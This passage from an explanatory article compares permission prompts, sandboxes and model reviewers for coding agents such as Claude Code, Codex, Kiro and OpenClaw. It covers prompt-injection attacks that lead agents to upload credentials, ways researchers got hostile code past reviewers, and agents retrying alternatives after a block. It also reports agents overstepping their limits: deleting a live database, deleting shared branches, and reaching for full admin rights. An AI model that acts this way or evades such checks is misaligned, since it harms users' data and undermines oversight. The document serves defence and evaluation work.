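*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. Users accepted the request more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement, apparently because years of clicking through such agreements had trained them to respond before reading. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and others, in which few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested during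 installation, or understood them.

Some warnings work despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past warnings about malware or fraudulent sites only about a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome.

Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* reports results for a different warning, shown when a browser could not verify a site's security certificate. Firefox users continued past it 33% of the time and Chrome users 70%. Both browsers were reporting the same kind of problem, so the warning's design may matter a lot. Part of the gap may come from differences between the people who chose each browser, but Akhawe and Felt concluded that security experts should not give up on warning users.

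Randomised experiments show that the design of a consent prompt affects what people choose. Böhme and Köpsell found that polite wording led fewer people to consent, as did buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time, and hiding an option behind extra clicks led many to choose one that was easier to reach. An approval prompt that offers "always allow" in one click and a narrower permission in three would probably push people towards "always allow".

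A browser warns of malware only when there is already reason to suspect the site, so a person who sees the warning has good reason to stop. A better layout cannot give approval prompts this advantage. The prompts in OpenClaw's `ask` mode would deserve the same attention only if something had first filtered out most of the safe commands.

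## Sandboxes and model reviewers in place of prompts

Agent programs can run most safe commands without asking a person first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. To ask less often, these products remembered earlier answers, asked about a whole plan at once, or let commands run freely inside a sandbox. Some also let the user switch the prompts off.

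Another method is risk-based screening, in which the program estimates how dangerous each action is and interrupts the user only for the dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues found no product that used it, but they cite a research prototype, RTBAS, that stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% in usefulness. Their finding was already out of date. Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions, on March 24, 2026. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April, and Amazon added one to Kiro in November.

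### Standing permissions and approved plans

A standing permission lets the agent repeat an action without asking again. It may last indefinitely, as "always allow" usually does, or for a limited time. OpenAI staff, for example, can approve a type of Codex action for the rest of a session.

These permissions accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most products make it easy to expand an agent's permissions and hard to reduce them again, and that none showed users how far those permissions had grown during a session. A user who has clicked "always allow" ten times may not know what the agent can now do without asking.

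With plan approval, the user makes one decision about the whole job. Devin, a coding agent, has the user approve a plan before it starts and review the proposed code changes at the end. As noted earlier, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

However, the agent writes its plan before it has read everything the job involves. In the example of the summarised web page, the user would rightly approve a plan to fetch and summarise the page, and the agent would encounter the hidden instruction afterwards. Plan approval stops the theft only if the program then refuses actions outside the plan. A long job needs a loose plan because the agent will encounter things it did not expect, and a loose plan allows more harmful actions.

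### Sandboxes

With a sandbox, the user decides once what commands may reach, and the program stops asking about commands that stay within those limits. Claude Code's sandbox combines the list of permitted domains described earlier with operating system features that block shell commands from changing files outside the working folder. The user sees a prompt only when a command needs to go beyond these limits.

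Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic gives no details of the measurement, and people whose work needs the network more often would probably see a smaller reduction. OpenAI's experience with Codex is similar. In a snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues give as an illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

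The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. If the network were open, a manipulated agent could send out any secret it could read. If the agent could change any file, it might alter the system to escape the sandbox and regain network access. In the web page example, a sandboxed command could still read the credentials file, but it could not contact the author's server. The user, who had asked for a summary, would see a request to connect to an unfamiliar site.

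Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such limits in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted misleading or malicious material in 23 coding tasks and ran six agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with individual security settings turned on and off. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded with it off | Attacks that succeeded with it on | Effect on useful work |
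|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything automatically | 29.2% | 95.6% | Increased |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | Fell by 24.5 percentage points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | Fell by 34.0 percentage points |

When tested, cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped many legitimate tasks that needed a connection. Restricting agents to a list of permitted commands reduced useful work only slightly, and forbidding certain commands increased it. However, Zhu and colleagues found that agents could sometimes achieve a forbidden result another way.

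A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover all of its tools, so Anthropic's documentation describes other arrangements, such as a container, that put the whole program inside the boundary. The documentation warns that any of these can still leak data if the agent has network access.

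### How auto mode reviews an action

Sandboxes reduce the number of prompts, but somebody still has to answer the rest. Auto mode gives that job to a model. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, an action went through these steps:

1. Fixed rules let through tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files. The user's own narrow permissions also applied, but auto mode set aside broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python program.
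2. Changes to files inside the project folder also went through, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. Everything else went to the model reviewer, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools. A fast filter gave a one-word answer, with instructions to block in case of doubt.
4. If the filter flagged the action, the same model looked at it again and reasoned about it before deciding.
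5. If the reviewer blocked the action, Claude received the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal.

The two passes save time and money, since most actions clear the fast filter and need no reasoning.

Anthropic gave the reviewer more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security and skipping the checks that protect shared systems. By default, the reviewer trusts only the user's current code project, but the user can add other trusted services.

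The reviewer also has to determine what the user authorised, and Anthropic instructed it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one of the company's examples, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user might have meant only the copies on the local machine. The reviewer should block the deletion because the request was vague and the action could not be undone.

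In auto mode, a separate check scans web pages and files for planted instructions before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. A planted instruction therefore works only if it gets past this check, Claude follows it, and the reviewer accepts the resulting action.

### Why the reviewer reads so little

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools.

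Removing the agent's explanations keeps them from misleading the reviewer, for instance with a claim that the user had already agreed. Removing the tool results protects the reviewer from prompt injection, since planted instructions arrive in web pages, files and other results. In the web page example, the reviewer would not receive the hidden line. Its input would show a request for a summary followed by a command that uploads credentials, and nothing in the request would justify the upload.

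Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to judge. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer may not know where a detail came from. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude names a particular one, the reviewer cannot tell whether Claude looked up the job's number or guessed it. Anthropic accepted this disadvantage to protect against injection.

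### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the first version on ordinary actions by its employees, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Artificial data thefts missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
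| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also missed more of the dangerous ones. If 5 of every 1,000 actions were dangerous, as in the earlier comparison of two reviewers, this version would catch about four of the five and block about four of the 995 harmless ones.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday accidents, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

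In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up a proposed change without agreeing to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

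### Stopping after repeated refusals

Auto mode has something like a rate limit on refusals. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If nobody is there to answer, the program ends the session.

The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying alternatives may eventually find one the reviewer allows. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and an overeager agent tries three of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one, but without a limit it would keep rising as the agent made more attempts.

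After a single refusal, by contrast, the session continues. Claude usually finds another way to do the task, so a wrongly blocked action often requires only one extra attempt.

### Later tests arranged by Anthropic

Anthropic changed the reviewer considerably before making it the default in August 2026. By then, the reviewer would never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request, so a user who wanted to send them had to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer also received more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

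In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic published three other comparisons alongside it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo Research then retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

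Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

This result is weaker evidence about the two reviewers than it seems. With no reviewer and no prompts, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol but 0.09% of the time, on average, against the Claude models. Codex's reviewer therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost no such attacks to prevent. The test also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published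 the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could have changed them. Ten repetitions of one scenario also don't count as ten different attacks, so even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the true success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4%.

The third comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each, counting an action as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting data from a live database. Of those sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

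This is the only one of the three to examine harm in real use, but Anthropic did not assign people to a mode at random. Users who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less dangerous work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an average session. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other, that alone could produce a gap.

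### Less favourable results from outside

Independent researchers have found larger gaps in auto mode. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues ran it on 682 tasks in which a careless agent could cause harm. They used models from other companies as both agent and reviewer, so they tested Anthropic's design more than the product people use. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent model worked without approval in a simpler program. The share of tasks completed without harm also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

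Auto mode did worse on the 102 tasks described earlier, in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them, compared with 71.6% without approval. The reviewer was given only a harmless-looking command. When Wu and colleagues replaced this reviewer with their own approver, which checks what a command does in a trial run, the harm rate fell to 6.9% on these tasks and to 10.0% on the larger set.

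Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that hostile code that looks harmless also got past auto mode in the product itself. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who ran the attack, put its success rate at 80%. In a few runs, Claude detected the hostile program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked Claude's command. Rehberger designed the attack for auto mode, whereas Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of scenarios developed against an older Claude model. A determined attacker is more likely to tailor the attack, as Rehberger did.

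The newest study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Of 143 actions that went beyond what the agent was allowed to do, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. A reviewer cannot reliably enforce a limit that nobody has stated. When the researchers stated the limits and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action.

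Once the limits were explicit, giving the reviewer tool results and facts about the target reduced its misses further. This is evidence against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results, at least for catching honest mistakes, though withholding them may still be safer against planted instructions.

### Reviewers in Codex, Kiro and OpenClaw

Other agents use the same idea but put the reviewer in different places.

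| Agent | What the reviewer checks | Decisions | Response to repeated refusals | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Actions that no fixed rule or narrow user rule settles | Allow, block | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | On for interactive sessions |
| Codex | Requests that need approval, mostly to go beyond the sandbox | Allow, block | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Off |
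| Kiro | Actions that no user rule covers | Allow, block, ask | Asks the user after 3 steps in a row with a blocked action | Off |
| OpenClaw | Commands that are not on the allowlist | Allow, block, ask | Asks a person after 3 in a row | Off |

According to Soldani, Claude Code still starts in manual mode when another program runs it without an interactive session.

Codex's reviewer handles the fewest actions because the sandbox deals with most of them first. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which approved 713 and blocked 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the blocked actions and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so the reviewer removed more than 99% of the interruptions.

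Trębacz and colleagues report that this reviewer blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in artificial tests. The 99.3% covers only injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. When deletion and tampering were included, the reviewer blocked 90.2%, although the researchers considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. Anthropic's tests were different, so these figures do not show which reviewer is better.

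OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can look at files for missing information. This lets it check facts that Claude Code's first reviewer could not see, but can also expose it to planted text. If the reviewer blocks an action the user wants, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse.

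OpenAI's testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and the company does not present the reviewer as a security guarantee. The reviewer also does not check actions inside the sandbox, so it cannot stop an agent from damaging the user's project there.

Kiro's reviewer can pass doubtful cases to the user. Giri and Raina report that during one week of use inside Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. The reviewer asked the user about roughly 2% of the actions it reviewed and blocked fewer than 1%. That is about 6 questions per 1,000 actions, far below the 158 prompts per 1,000 in Kiro's earlier figures, though the two samples may not be comparable. These results show that the reviewer rarely interrupts users, but Amazon's announcement doesn't include the share of harmful actions it catches, so it doesn't establish that the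 reviewer is safe.

OpenClaw's developers modelled their reviewer on the one in Codex. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an "allow" decision permits one run of a low- or medium-risk command. If the reviewer is unsure or fails, OpenClaw prompts a person to decide.

In Kiro and OpenClaw, a command that the user has already allowed never reaches the model reviewer, so a broad rule for Python lets any Python program run without review. Claude Code ignores such broad rules in auto mode. OpenAI leaves them in place for Codex but advises against them. An OpenClaw owner should therefore check the allowlist before switching on the reviewer.

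### The case against relying on a model

On the day auto mode was released, Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he distrusts any protection against prompt injection that depends on AI, because it is "non-deterministic by nature". A model reviewer may block an action in one session and allow a similar one in the next, while a sandbox that forbids a connection blocks it every time. An attacker who reaches many users needs only some of the attempts to work. If the reviewer missed 7% of attacks, an attacker who attacked 1,000 users once each would get past it about 70 times.

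The August results did not change Willison's mind about this. He wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Wang and colleagues add that better models will not remove the problem entirely. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, as the November study also suggests. The same planted text may also mislead a model that guards another model. Anthropic partly addresses this second point by hiding tool results from the reviewer, but Rehberger's attack succeeded anyway.

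But a sandbox cannot determine whether the user wanted an action. It will permit a harmful upload to an approved site, or the deletion of every file in the project folder. Anthropic reports that when one of its staff asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A model reviewer can detect that mismatch. It is sensible to use a sandbox to prevent the worst outcomes and a reviewer for the rest, as Codex does. If the agent reads material from strangers, the sandbox is the better choice for an owner who can use only one.

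Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers depend on. In March, it said auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. Few people check hundreds of routine commands that carefully, but they may well do so for one planned change whose effects they understand. Users of Claude Code and Kiro can write a rule that always requires their approval for particular actions, such as updating a live website, and leave the rest to the reviewer.
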